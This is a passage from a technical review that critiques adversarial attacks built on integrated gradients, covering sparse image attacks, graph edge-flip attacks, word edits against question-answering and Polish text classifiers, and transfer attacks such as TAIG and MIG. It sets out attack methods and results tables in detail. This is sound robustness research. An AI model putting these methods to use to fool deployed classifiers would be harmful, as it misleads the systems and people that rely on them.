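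The five attacks compared with IUA were also the wrong ones for judging it on L0. Four of them do not try to leave any input unchanged, and the Carlini–Wagner attack in these tests changed nearly every value, so it was evidently not the L0 version. JSMA, Modas and colleagues' SparseFool and GreedyFool were all available by 2021, but Wang and colleagues tested none of them. On MNIST, JSMA changed 32 pixels, compared with IUA's 83 values, even though JSMA had to reach a particular wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the medians for SparseFool and GreedyFool correspond to at most 39 and 12 colour values, compared with IUA's average of 283. The networks differ, and a few hard images probably inflate IUA's average, since its standard deviation is 472, but these factors are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

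The L1 results look wrong because, on MNIST, the version of IUA that penalises L1 produced perturbations with an average L1 norm five times that of the version that penalises L2. Wang and colleagues infer that the L1 penalty suits tabular data better than images. A simpler explanation is that the L1 version did not work as intended, since it is unclear where the proximal step was applied.

The results for IFPA and IUA are also hard to reconcile. IUA can try every number of inputs up to all 3,072, so it should succeed on at least as many CIFAR-10 images as IFPA with 190. Yet IFPA's success rate exceeded 90%, while IUA's was only 83.24%. Wang and colleagues must have used different settings or images for the two, or else IUA's optimiser got stuck on images where IFPA's did not.

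### The same attack against a better baseline

In a follow-up, *DI-AA*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) included a stronger Carlini–Wagner attack and ran IWA again, together with a new attack. The new attack keeps IUA's one-at-a-time procedure but replaces integrated gradients with deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the logit back through the network layer by layer and gives the inputs non-negative shares that add up to the logit.

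| Data and attack | Success rate | L0 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, IWA | 91.83% | 10.19 | 2.90 |
| NSL-KDD, DI-AA | 100.00% | 18.94 | 1.76 |
| NSL-KDD, Carlini–Wagner | 100.00% | 121.58 | 3.60 |
| MNIST, IWA | 99.83% | 43.96 | 10.72 |
| MNIST, DI-AA | 100.00% | 100.03 | 3.14 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 100.00% | 757.24 | 1.13 |
| CIFAR-10, IWA | 98.98% | 182.07 | 10.11 |
| CIFAR-10, DI-AA | 99.94% | 485.51 | 1.57 |
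| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 99.98% | 3,071.86 | 0.14 |

IWA still changes the fewest values on all three data sets, but on images Carlini–Wagner now has a much smaller L2 norm. The IWA rows seem to be in standardised units again, because the average L1 norm on MNIST was 61.27, more than the number of changed values. On the ordinary scale, IWA's L2 norm on MNIST is about 3.3, still three times Carlini–Wagner's 1.13. In the original tests, Carlini–Wagner's norm was about 6.1 on that scale. The networks differed, but a fivefold difference in the norm supports the suspicion that the original baseline was badly set up.

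On the traffic records, Carlini–Wagner's average L2 perturbation is larger than IWA's, the reverse of the original result. Carlini–Wagner's standard deviation of 6.52 suggests that a few of its perturbations were very large. The two papers used different networks and different numbers of records, so neither establishes which attack is better in L2 on this data.

The same lead authors, Wang and colleagues, gave up integrated gradients, citing three weaknesses: the result depends on the baseline, the computation is slow, and the attributions do not add up to the network's output. The third objection is weak, because an attack that only ranks the inputs does not need the attributions to add up to a particular total. They also show a digit "2" for which integrated gradients assign attribution to the background. With an exactly black baseline, exactly black pixels would get zero attribution, so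 their baseline probably did not match black in the network's units.

The new ranking did not make the attack sparser. DI-AA changed at least about twice as many values as IWA, but step size also affects this count, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking. On CIFAR-10, DI-AA takes up to 17 steps with a step setting of 0.001 before it starts changing another input. If each step moves an input by about that much, the input has moved by at most about 0.017 before the attack adds the next one, so the change is spread over many inputs. Larger steps would give a lower L0 and a higher L2 with the same ranking.

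On an MNIST network trained to resist attack, IWA changed 626 of the 784 pixels on average and succeeded on only 8.64% of the images. DI-AA succeeded on 9.08%. Neither attack limits how much it can change an image, so in principle both could always succeed by turning it into a different digit. The optimiser evidently got stuck long before that point, and the ranking did not prevent this.

### Integrated gradients against other rankings

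Neither paper runs the obvious test of keeping the attack fixed and changing only the ranking. Wang and colleagues justify their choice with a picture of a digit in which integrated gradients look sharper than the plain gradient. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, had already run something close to the missing test to judge explanations.

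They take the K inputs that a method ranks highest, allow PGD to change only those, and look for the smallest L2 perturbation that flips the label. A good ranking gives the attack useful inputs, so the perturbation is small. They repeat this for different values of K, plot the size against K and measure the area under the curve, which should be as low as possible. These are averages over 100 examples from each data set, where Yahoo! Answers is a collection of texts that a network sorts by topic:

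| Ranking | MNIST | ImageNet | Yahoo! Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 193.75 | 56.11 | 7.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 91.97 | 46.28 | 3.14 |
| Plain gradient | 91.72 | 45.53 | 2.91 |
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 43.97 | 2.41 |

Integrated gradients are much better than a random order on MNIST and on text, and 18% better on ImageNet. They are no better than the plain gradient on any of the three. The differences from the plain gradient on the two image datasets are too small to mean much with 100 examples, but they don't support the claim that the gradient is too imprecise to choose inputs. Hsieh and colleagues were surprised by how well the gradient worked, and suspect that it benefits from not needing a baseline.

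The reverse test let PGD change every input except the top K. Here a good ranking makes the attack harder, so a larger area is better. The plain gradient scored higher than integrated gradients on both MNIST (88.00 against 85.98) and ImageNet (27.13 against 26.01).

Greedy-AS, their own method, runs the attack on many random combinations of inputs and estimates how much each input reduces the necessary perturbation on average. It then adds the best inputs to the selected set and repeats the estimate for the rest. This accounts for inputs that matter only together, like x₁ and x₂ in the example above. Its area is smaller than that of integrated gradients by 10% on MNIST, 5% on ImageNet and 23% on text. On digits, it selects black background as well as white strokes, including background pixels that would turn a 7 into a 9 if they were white. Integrated gradients with a black baseline assigns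 zero attribution to these background pixels. Greedy-AS is expected to lead because it directly optimises the score in the table, but its results show that both gradient rankings can be improved.

The test has limits for a sparse attacker, because it measures L2 for a given number of inputs, whereas IUA looks for the smallest number of inputs at any L2. A single area under the curve could also hide a difference at small K. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) objects to tests of this kind because the perturbed samples may lie outside the data the model was built for. This is a fair concern when testing explanations, but it doesn't matter to an attacker, who only needs the input to be misclassified.

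### Sparse attacks after IWA

Later sparse attacks mostly abandoned the separate ranking. *AutoAdversary* criticises JSMA, SparseFool and GreedyFool for choosing pixels by a hand-made rule and attacking them in a separate step, and the same criticism applies to IWA. *AutoAdversary* instead trains a network to select the pixels. The network takes the current perturbation as input and returns a number between 0 and 1 for every colour value. A penalty on the sum of these numbers keeps the selection small. The numbers can take any value in that range at the start, and a scaling factor gradually pushes them towards 0 or 1. An input that looks unimportant at first can therefore still be selected later, whereas IUA can add it only after reaching it in the ranking.

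*AutoAdversary* also limits the largest single change, because a few strongly altered pixels are easy to see. In one of its examples, the attack has to change 0.15% of the values under a loose limit and 4.36% under a strict one. IWA sets no such limit, so its L0 figures should be compared with results under the loose limit.

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, adapt PGD to sparse perturbations and combine it with a black-box attack to test defences more reliably. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a smooth substitute for the L0 count, as σ-zero does, and can apply it to single values, whole pixels or groups of neighbouring pixels. It reports success on every image from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The regions that the attack selects also serve as the explanation, so the method needs no attribution beforehand.

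What counts as a small change is less clear for tabular data. In Wang and colleagues' traffic records, each discrete feature becomes a group of columns, of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. IUA can change any column by any fraction, so a perturbed record can be partly one protocol and partly another. Such a record cannot exist, however few values the attack changed. The Carlini–Wagner results on these data have the same problem, and they alter practically every column.

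*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compares five attacks on eleven tabular data sets. It counts sparsity as one of four aspects of an imperceptible change, along with the distance from the original record, how far the new record departs from the usual distribution of the data, and how much the attack alters sensitive features. Its survey of white-box attacks covers FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and LowProFool, none of which ranks inputs by integrated gradients. LowProFool, a version of DeepFool for tables, measures each feature's importance from its correlation coefficient, but uses importance in the opposite way to IWA. It penalizes changes to important features more heavily, because a person checking the record is more likely to look at those features.

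## Graph edges and words: inputs that change in whole steps

A pixel can change by any amount, but a citation between two papers is either present or absent, as is a word in a question. The size of a perturbation to such inputs is the number of edges or words changed. An attacker who overshoots the decision boundary cannot scale the change back, so the only way to make the perturbation smaller is to choose better edges or words.

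A graph consists of nodes connected by edges. Its adjacency matrix A has a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and a 0 for every other pair. A graph neural network uses a node's own features and those of its neighbours to classify the node, for example to classify a paper by topic. The attacker changes entries of A from 0 to 1 to add edges and from 1 to 0 to remove them.

### The slope at zero and the effect of a flip

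Suppose a target node could gain two edges, a and b, and its margin is

m(a, b) = 0.6 + 0.5a − 1.5a² − b + 2ab

With neither edge present, the margin is 0.6. Adding edge a lowers the margin to −0.4 and changes the label, even though the slope for a is initially 0.5, which suggests an increase. The margin does rise for a tiny increase in a, but the slope turns negative as a grows, and the attacker has to raise a all the way to 1.

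Averaging the slope from 0 to 1 solves this. With b at 0, the slope for a at position s is 0.5 − 3s, which averages to −1, exactly the change in the margin. By completeness, the average equals the change in the margin for any single flip. A sum over a finite number of points only approximates it, giving −1.3 with five points and −1.075 with twenty.

Adding b alone also lowers the margin by 1. Adding both edges leaves the margin at its original 0.6, because the term 2ab is zero along the path that adds either edge alone and 2 when both edges exist.

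| Edges added | Change predicted by the slopes at (0, 0) | Change predicted by separate paths | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | +0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| b | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| a and b | −0.5 | −2 | 0 |

A single path that raises a and b together gives the correct total but attributes 0 to each edge, so the attacker would not learn that either edge alone changes the label.

Both errors occur in real networks. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, found edges whose gradient has the wrong sign for a whole flip. They also found many pairs of edges whose joint effect differs from their separate effects, sometimes with the direction reversed.

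A simpler way to measure the effect of flipping one edge is to flip it and run the network. One forward pass gives the exact change in the output, which integrated gradients only approximates by using twenty gradients along a path. Integrated gradients can save computation only if many edges share one path, and then each edge's score depends on how the other edges change along it.

### IG-FGSM and IG-JSMA

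*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) brought integrated gradients to graph attacks. Its two attacks, IG-FGSM and IG-JSMA, rank edges and binary node features, such as whether a paper contains a certain word. IG-FGSM attributes the loss, and IG-JSMA attributes the predicted probability of a class. Neither takes a step of size ε, as FGSM does, or searches for pairs of inputs, as JSMA does, so they share little with those methods beyond the quantity they differentiate.

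The baseline depends on the kind of change. For removing an edge it is the all-zero matrix, a graph without edges, and for adding one it is the all-one matrix, in which every node is connected to every other. The scores are

removing: (Aᵢⱼ − 0) × average slope of F with respect to Aᵢⱼ

adding: (1 − Aᵢⱼ) × average slope of F with respect to Aᵢⱼ

The factor is 0 for impossible changes, such as adding an edge that already exists. To lower the winning class's probability, an attacker should remove edges with large positive scores and add edges with large negative ones. The untargeted version of IG-JSMA then works as follows:

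1. Compute the scores of all edges and features in the original graph.
2. Sort the edges and the features into two lists.
3. Compare the top entries of the two lists, flip the one with the higher priority and move down that list.
4. Repeat step 3 until the number of changes reaches the budget Δ.

As printed, the listing flips the feature when the edge has the higher score, which is backwards if a high score means high priority. The attacker can also skip changes that would disturb the graph's statistics too much.

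IG-JSMA is greedy but never recomputes its scores. It also doesn't check the label during the loop, so it is a fixed-budget attack. In the example above, with exact scores for each edge and a budget of 2, it would add a, which changes the label, and then b, which changes it back.

It is unclear which path the scores use. Wu and colleagues' formula scales only the entry Aᵢⱼ, which would make the score exact for a single flip. But their text sets the whole matrix to the baseline, and they advertise parallel computation, which suggests that all edges share one path. A shared path is a poor guide to which edges to add. Cora-ML, one of their citation networks, has 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges, while the all-one matrix connects about 3.7 million pairs. Halfway along the path, every missing edge still has a weight of 0.5, so a paper's few real neighbours have little influence among thousands of others.

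Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, evidently read the method as scoring each edge separately. They object that the attack is limited to small graphs, because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes and each edge needs several gradient computations.

### Results on three graphs

Wu and colleagues tested IG-JSMA on Cora-ML, on the citation network Citeseer (3,327 nodes, 4,732 edges) and on Polblogs, a network of political blogs (1,490 nodes, 19,025 edges). They attacked a graph convolutional network (GCN), which repeatedly averages the features of neighbouring nodes, and retrained it on the altered graph before measuring the effect of the attack.

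With 100 random target nodes in each of three graphs, the GCN still classified 4%, 6% and 4% of the targets correctly after JSMA with plain gradients, and 0%, 1% and 1% after IG-JSMA. In total, that is 14 of 300 nodes compared with 2, so IG-JSMA's advantage is probably real, though both attacks nearly always succeeded.

A second test used 40 nodes per graph and included Nettack, an attack that greedily chooses changes with the help of a simplified linear network. Here the margin is a difference between probabilities instead of logits, so it lies between −1 and 1:

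| Attack | Cora-ML, average margin | Cora-ML, still correct | Citeseer, average margin | Citeseer, still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −0.833 | 2.5% | −0.777 | 2.5% |
| JSMA | −0.828 | 0% | −0.806 | 5% |
| Nettack | −0.839 | 2.5% | −0.787 | 2.5% |
| IG-JSMA | −0.897 | 0% | −0.876 | 2.5% |

IG-JSMA has the lowest margins, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it outperforms the others. But 2.5% is a single node, so the attacks have practically the same success rate. The lower margin means the GCN is more confident in its wrong answer, which doesn't help an attacker who wants the smallest change. Wu and colleagues don't report Δ or the number of edits each attack needed, so their results don't show that integrated gradients find smaller perturbations.

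### How many edges are necessary?

*Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) presents MiBTack, an attack that looks for the smallest number of edge flips that makes the network misclassify a given node. Like FMN, it shrinks its budget after a success and enlarges it after a failure. During the search an edge can have a fractional weight, but MiBTack rounds every non-zero change up to a whole flip before it checks the label.

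MiBTack, Nettack and FGA all fooled a GCN on each of 250 target nodes per graph. FGA flips the edge with the best plain gradient, then recomputes the gradient. On Pubmed, a third citation network, FGA needed 357 edges in total, Nettack 354 and MiBTack 348. On Polblogs, where nodes have far more neighbours, FGA needed 2,038, Nettack 2,011 and MiBTack 1,961.

FGA thus needed only 3% to 4% more edges than the best attack. Zhang and colleagues did not test integrated gradients, but on these graphs a better ranking could save few edges unless MiBTack is far from the minimum. That gap is unlikely to be large on Pubmed, where MiBTack averages just 1.4 edges per node. If flipping one edge changes the label of a correctly classified node, the perturbation is minimal, since flipping none would leave the label unchanged. An attacker can check whether one flip is enough for a Cora-ML node by trying all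 2,707 possible flips of its own edges.

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing the path itself. Their attack, AtkSE, alters up to 5% of a graph's edges before the victim network trains on it. In each round, it discards edges whose plain gradient has the wrong sign and keeps the 64 with the largest gradients. For each of these, it averages the gradient at five points along the edge's own flip, then flips the best edge. When they removed this stage, the victim's accuracy rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across eight combinations of graph and network (range −0.2 to 2.0), so the path helped the attack a little at the same number of edits.

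The preselection may lose part of the potential gain. Edge a in the example has a plain gradient with the wrong sign, so AtkSE would discard it before computing the path. The path also doesn't save much computation. Because AtkSE moves 16 candidates at once, it needs 20 gradient computations per round. By comparison, 64 forward passes would give the exact effect of every candidate on the surrogate's loss, with the surrogate's weights held fixed.

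EvA, by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, uses no gradients. It maintains a population of candidate perturbations, each a list of edges to flip, and measures the network's accuracy under each. It keeps the best lists, combines parts of them into new ones and makes random changes. Because it tests all the flips in a list together, it accounts for their interactions. EvA reduced accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best previous attack. This is a much larger gain than AtkSE got from its path, although the two experiments used different networks and rules.

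Other recent work on graph attacks makes little use of integrated gradients. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses Nettack, FGA and a related attack, SGA, as its baselines. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) again finds that FGA and Nettack perform similarly. In *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary integrated gradients are poorly suited to graphs because they assume continuous data. They propose a version for graphs, but use it for explanation rather than attacks.

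### Altered questions

Researchers have used integrated gradients on text mainly to find which words a network relies on. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) applied them to three question-answering networks, which represent each word as a vector of numbers. The baseline is an empty question, made of the vectors that normally fill unused space, while the accompanying image or table stays the same.

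The path thus removes all the words at once, and the points along it don't correspond to real words. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line with points close to real words, and *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) moves one word at a time. In either case, the attribution measures a word's contribution relative to a baseline, not the effect of an attacker replacing it with a specific substitute.

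Mudrakarta and colleagues looked for words that had the highest attribution in many questions. In a network that answers questions about images, these were mostly generic words such as "what", "how" and "there", while informative nouns often got very little attribution. With every word except "color" deleted from all questions, the network kept more than half of its original accuracy, though it kept 44% even with empty questions.

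They then wrote phrases by hand from the generic words and put them in front of the questions. "In not many words" shouldn't affect the answer, but it reduced accuracy from 61.1% to 32.5%. They did the same for a network that answers questions about tables, where they also tried the phrases at the end of the question. As a control, they used phrases made of words with low attribution, such as "tell me". Here a question counts as correct only if the network withstands every phrase in the group:

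| Questions about | Original accuracy | With phrases from high-attribution words | With control phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 61.1% | 19% | 46.9% |
| Tables | 33.5% | 3.3% | 27.1% |

For tables, the comparison is uneven, with four attack phrases against two controls. But even the weakest attack phrase lowered accuracy to 23.5%, compared with 29.5% for the strongest control. The attributions clearly helped find harmful words. However, Mudrakarta and colleagues did not try the plain gradient or any other ranking, so the result doesn't show that the path average was necessary.

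These perturbations aren't minimal either, since the phrases added to questions about images are four to six words long and nobody tried to shorten them. Deleting words worked less well. Removing uninformative words such as "at" and "the" from the questions about tables lowered accuracy only to 28.5%.

The third network answered questions about a paragraph of text. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 attempts at an earlier attack, which adds a misleading sentence to the paragraph. When the added sentence lacked a high-attribution noun or adjective from the question, 63% of the attempts failed, compared with 40% of the others. An attacker could therefore use attributions to decide which words of the question to keep in the added sentence. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) also used integrated gradients to guide manual changes to questions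 about images.

### Counting words

Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, automated the choice of which words to alter in Polish texts. They ranked the words with several methods, including integrated gradients and plain gradients, then altered the top-ranked ones by adding typing errors, misplacing spaces or substituting related words. They measured how the success rate changed with the number of altered words. SHAP, which estimates a word's contribution by removing different combinations of words, had the highest success rate, and they used it for their main tests on large language models. This is evidence that integrated gradients is not the best ranking method for few-word edits, at least for these classifiers.

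Even so, the edits seldom fooled the classifiers used for the ranking. Their success rate against a Polish version of the language model RoBERTa ranged from 2% on cyberbullying to 17% on product reviews, averaged over ranking methods, kinds of edit and numbers of words.

Changing a single word can also be enough to fool networks that rank documents for a search query. In *One Word is Enough* (2026), it moved the document up the ranking in as many as 91% of cases. The paper's best method uses gradients to choose the word. No attack can change fewer words, so a method based on integrated gradients could at most succeed more often.

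### Small counts and meaning

A small norm is supposed to ensure that a person would still give a perturbed photograph its original label, but a small number of changed edges or words does not ensure this. Chrabąszcz and colleagues give the example of the Polish word "kąt" (angle), which becomes "kat" (executioner) when one diacritical mark is dropped. If the correct label changes with the input, a network is not wrong to change its answer.

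Mudrakarta and colleagues also found the opposite failure. In questions about images, they replaced the subject with an unrelated noun that usually got low attribution, such as "tweet" or "childhood". The network still gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Changing the subject usually changes the correct answer or makes the question meaningless, but a test that checks only for changed answers would count these cases as robust.

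On real graphs, people can't easily tell whether a few new edges have changed a node's true class. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) therefore uses synthetic graphs, for which the most likely class follows from the rules that generated them. In one setting, where an attack could change two more edges than the target node already had, the true class could change for 99.4% of target nodes. That budget is large enough to replace all of a node's connections, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that flip only one or two edges.

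Wu and colleagues show that even a few edits can be conspicuous. The attacks they studied tend to connect the target to nodes that share no features with it. When they deleted all such edges before training, the GCN again correctly classified 75% of the nodes attacked by IG-JSMA on Cora-ML and 80% on Citeseer. For Nettack, the figures were 60% and 77.5%. An attacker who expects this filter has to choose edges between nodes that share features, and may need more of them.

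Attacks on text often replace words only with synonyms to preserve the meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined four common ways of choosing substitutes and found that many of the resulting words were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. Filters that compare word or sentence vectors did not reliably remove these words. *One Word is Enough* reports a similarity of about 0.98 between the original and altered documents on a measure of this kind, but a long document with one changed word would score high even if that word reversed its message.

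## Using integrated gradients as the direction of each step

When an L-infinity limit lets an attacker change every pixel slightly, the attacker only has to decide whether to raise or lower each one, and can use the sign of its attribution to do so. Huang and Kong used this idea in their Transferable Attack based on Integrated Gradients (TAIG). They designed it to fool networks whose internals the attacker cannot access, so their results bear only indirectly on the smallest white-box perturbation.

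### TAIG-S and TAIG-R

TAIG-S takes the step x − α · sign(IG(x)) introduced earlier, where IG is computed for the true class's logit f with a black image as the baseline. Like I-FGSM, it can repeat this step many times within a perturbation budget, recomputing the direction each time.

With a black baseline, an attribution has the same sign as the average slope along the path, unless the pixel is exactly black:

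sign(IGᵢ(x)) = sign(Σₛ ∂f(s·x/S)/∂xᵢ), for s = 1, …, S

The images s·x/S are copies of x at brightness levels up to full. TAIG-S sums their gradients and uses the sign of the total to choose whether to raise or lower each pixel. Suppose the logit's slope with respect to one pixel is 2 at a third of full brightness, 1 at two thirds and −1 at full brightness. An attack that used only the gradient at x would raise the pixel to reduce the logit, but TAIG-S lowers the pixel because the three slopes sum to 2.

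TAIG-R bends the path. It divides the straight line into E segments and shifts each turning point by random noise:

xₑ = (e/E)·x + v, with every entry of v drawn uniformly between −τ and τ

TAIG-R computes the integrated gradients of each segment of the path, using the start of the segment as the baseline, and adds them up. Completeness still holds, as it does on any path. Huang and Kong used 30 segments, computed one gradient per segment, and set τ to the perturbation budget. TAIG-R therefore combines gradients from darkened, noisy copies of the image.

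### Does the attribution have the gradient's sign?

Huang and Kong argue that the sign of an attribution approximates the sign of the gradient. By completeness, the logit equals the sum of the attributions plus a constant, its value for the black image. Its slope with respect to input j is therefore the sum of the slopes of all the attributions:

∂f/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ ∂IGᵢ/∂xⱼ

They drop the cross-derivatives (the terms where i and j differ) and keep only ∂IGⱼ/∂xⱼ. They then replace this derivative with a finite difference over a backward step h that ends where the attribution is zero. This gives IGⱼ/h, which has the same sign as the attribution because h is positive.

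The cross-derivatives vanish only if the network's second derivatives are zero along the whole path. Huang and Kong assume this for ReLU networks, and it is true inside each linear region. But the path crosses from one region to another, and changing an input moves the crossing points. Take f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with the baseline (0, 0). The function stays flat until s reaches 1/(x₁ + x₂), so

IG₁ = x₁ × (1 − 1/(x₁ + x₂))

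∂IG₁/∂x₂ = x₁/(x₁ + x₂)²

At (1, 1), this cross-derivative is 1/4. The derivative of IG₁ with respect to x₁ is 3/4, and by symmetry the derivative of IG₂ with respect to x₁ is 1/4. These two derivatives add up to the correct slope of 1, so leaving out the cross-derivative gives the wrong slope.

The assumption that there are no cross-derivatives would also imply that the gradient at x equals the average gradient along the path, and that the signs agree on every pixel that is not black. Both hold for the networks without biases that Hesse and colleagues studied, but in the example the gradient is 1 and the average is 1/2.

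The backward difference is also doubtful. A pixel's attribution is certain to reach zero only when the pixel turns black, so h may not be a small step and may span most of the pixel's range. A forward difference with the same target would give −IGⱼ/h, and the attack would raise the true class's logit. Huang and Kong choose the backward difference because it gives the sign they need. They add that the last points on the path lie close to x, where the gradients resemble the gradient at x. This is a better reason to expect some agreement, but we cannot tell from it how much.

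Agreement measured on ResNet50 was 68% for the straight path (TAIG-S), as mentioned earlier, and only 58% for the random path (TAIG-R). If agreement doesn't depend on the size of the slope, the formula for step size implies that, to first order, a white-box step must be 2.8 times as large as the gradient's for TAIG-S and 6.3 times as large for TAIG-R.

But this predicts the wrong order for large steps. With a single step of 0.03, TAIG-S fooled ResNet50 on 84.00% of images and TAIG-R on 92.92%. Perhaps the random path estimates more of the steep slopes correctly. A step of 0.03 is also far too long for a first-order estimate. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta found an average L2 distance of 0.55 on an ordinary ResNet-50, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.0014 per value, so this step is about 21 times as large. The one-step test does not include the plain gradient or show which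 direction is best close to the boundary.

### Transfer from ResNet50

For their main test, Huang and Kong took 5,000 ImageNet validation images that all their networks classified correctly. They built perturbations on ResNet50 and tried them on Inception v3, PNASNet, SENet, DenseNet and MobileNet. They compared TAIG with three other attacks. AOA ("attack on attention") changes the map of image regions that the network relies on. SI ("scale invariance") averages gradients over five scaled copies of the image. LinBP ("linear backpropagation") computes the gradient as if some of the network's ReLUs were linear. These are the average success rates on the five target networks:

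| Attack | Size 0.03 | Size 0.05 | Size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOA | 23.08% | 35.22% | 62.22% |
| SI | 27.00% | 44.82% | 66.98% |
| TAIG-S | 31.72% | 52.13% | 77.15% |
| LinBP | 47.05% | 75.33% | 96.42% |
| TAIG-R | 52.82% | 79.83% | 96.90% |

TAIG-S beats SI, which also averages over scaled copies, but is well behind LinBP. TAIG-R has the highest average transfer rate at every perturbation size, although LinBP does better on SENet. The noise in TAIG-R helps much more than a precise integral does. In a separate test, raising the number of integration points from 20 to 70 left the average transfer rate of TAIG-S between 33% and 34%.

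All five attacks fooled the surrogate on 100% of images at every perturbation size in this table, so the table cannot show which attack needs the smallest perturbation. The four attacks in another table still succeeded on 99.80% to 99.98% of images at 4/255 (about 0.016). To compare minimum perturbations, Huang and Kong would have had to reduce the perturbation size until the attacks began to fail, or search for the smallest successful size for each image, as AttackBench does.

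A perturbation has to be much larger to transfer to other networks than to fool the surrogate. At 4/255, TAIG-R fooled the surrogate, ResNet50, on 99.96% of images but the other networks on 21.99%. At 8/255 it fooled the others on 53.73%, and at 16/255 on 88.15%.

Integrated gradients can also replace the gradient inside another attack. Huang and Kong tried this with a momentum attack that uses diverse inputs, randomly resizing and padding the image before computing the gradient. For perturbations of size 0.03, the average transfer rate rose from 27.78% to 45.35% with TAIG-S and 63.39% with TAIG-R, but each step needed about 30 gradient computations instead of one.

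They conclude that TAIG-R performs similarly with other surrogates, but one of their averages is wrong. At 16/255 they report an average of 90.69% for Inception v3, but the five results in that row average 70.69%. The averages for the other three surrogates range from 88% to 93%, so Inception v3 was clearly worse.

### Momentum Integrated Gradients

Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, combined integrated gradients with momentum. They wanted perturbations that transfer between convolutional networks, which look for local patterns with small filters, and vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate every patch to the others. Their attack, Momentum Integrated Gradients (MIG), puts integrated gradients in place of the gradient in MI-FGSM:

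gₜ = μ · gₜ₋₁ + IG(xₜ₋₁) / ‖IG(xₜ₋₁)‖₁

Ma and colleagues use 20 points on the path, 25 steps, a budget of 16/255 and μ = 1. They define f as the probability of a class. If that is the true class, moving each pixel along the sign of gₜ, as MI-FGSM does, raises that probability, so an implementation has to attribute a loss or the negative of the probability instead.

The ablation study isolates the effect of the attributions. It measures the success on ViT-L, a large vision transformer, of perturbations built on four other networks: two vision transformers (DeiT-S and DeiT-B) and two convolutional networks (MNAS and Inception v4).

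| Surrogate | Iterative, gradient | Iterative, IG | With momentum, gradient | With momentum, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 52.45% | 62.19% | 61.50% | 86.33% |
| DeiT-B | 45.90% | 65.91% | 60.17% | 87.85% |
| MNAS | 18.22% | 28.83% | 23.05% | 37.45% |
| Inception v4 | 17.84% | 27.36% | 16.79% | 50.25% |

Integrated gradients improved transfer in all eight comparisons, and the gain was larger with momentum. But in a single step they did worse than the gradient with all four surrogates. With DeiT-S, for example, success fell from 40.23% to 19.87%. Ma and colleagues suggest that one step along the attributions does not affect the loss enough.

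Their explanation for the better transfer is less convincing. They credit implementation invariance, the property that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. The plain gradient also has this property, since identical functions have identical gradients, so implementation invariance cannot explain why integrated gradients transfer better.

Ma et al. and Huang and Kong also point out, with examples, that attribution maps look similar across networks. Part of this similarity is built into the definition, because every network's map multiplies the average slope by the same image. TAIG uses only the signs, which removes the image factor. The average slopes would therefore have to agree across networks to explain the transfer, and the examples do not show whether they do.

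Ma and colleagues also tried two surrogates at once, the convolutional network VGG19 and DeiT-S. Averaging their integrated gradients gave a mean success rate of 91.41%, and averaging their logits gave 91.33%. They take the close match as a sign that attributions depend more on a network's output than on its implementation. But similar results are unsurprising because integrated gradients are linear, meaning that the attributions of a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their attributions. The two methods would be identical if the attack attributed logits.

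### MuMoDIG

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024) changed the integration path in *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path*. They first replaced the single black baseline with several arbitrary ones, such as noisy images. The attack's success rate on the surrogate, ResNet-18, fell from 100% to 18.6%. The factor xᵢ − bᵢ again reverses the step for pixels darker than their baseline.

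To fix this, they require monotonic paths, on which no pixel gets darker between the baseline and the image. To build such baselines, they sort the values in each colour channel, divide them at random into regions and replace every value with the lowest in its region. If a channel contains 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and the division falls in the middle, the baseline is 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6. The differences from the image are 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.3. None is negative, so multiplying by them never reverses the sign of a gradient.

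The full attack is called Multiple Monotonic Diversified Integrated Gradients (MuMoDIG). It also transforms the image at random before computing the attributions, either by resizing and padding it or by an affine transformation, such as a rotation or shift. Ren and colleagues tested each stage on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255. The averages cover seven other networks and five defences:

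| Version | Average transfer |
|---|---|
| MIG, one black baseline | 50.8% |
| Six arbitrary baselines | 13.6% |
| One monotonic baseline | 53.0% |
| Six monotonic baselines | 56.4% |
| With transformed images, all paths kept | 61.6% |
| MuMoDIG, non-monotonic paths removed | 73.9% |

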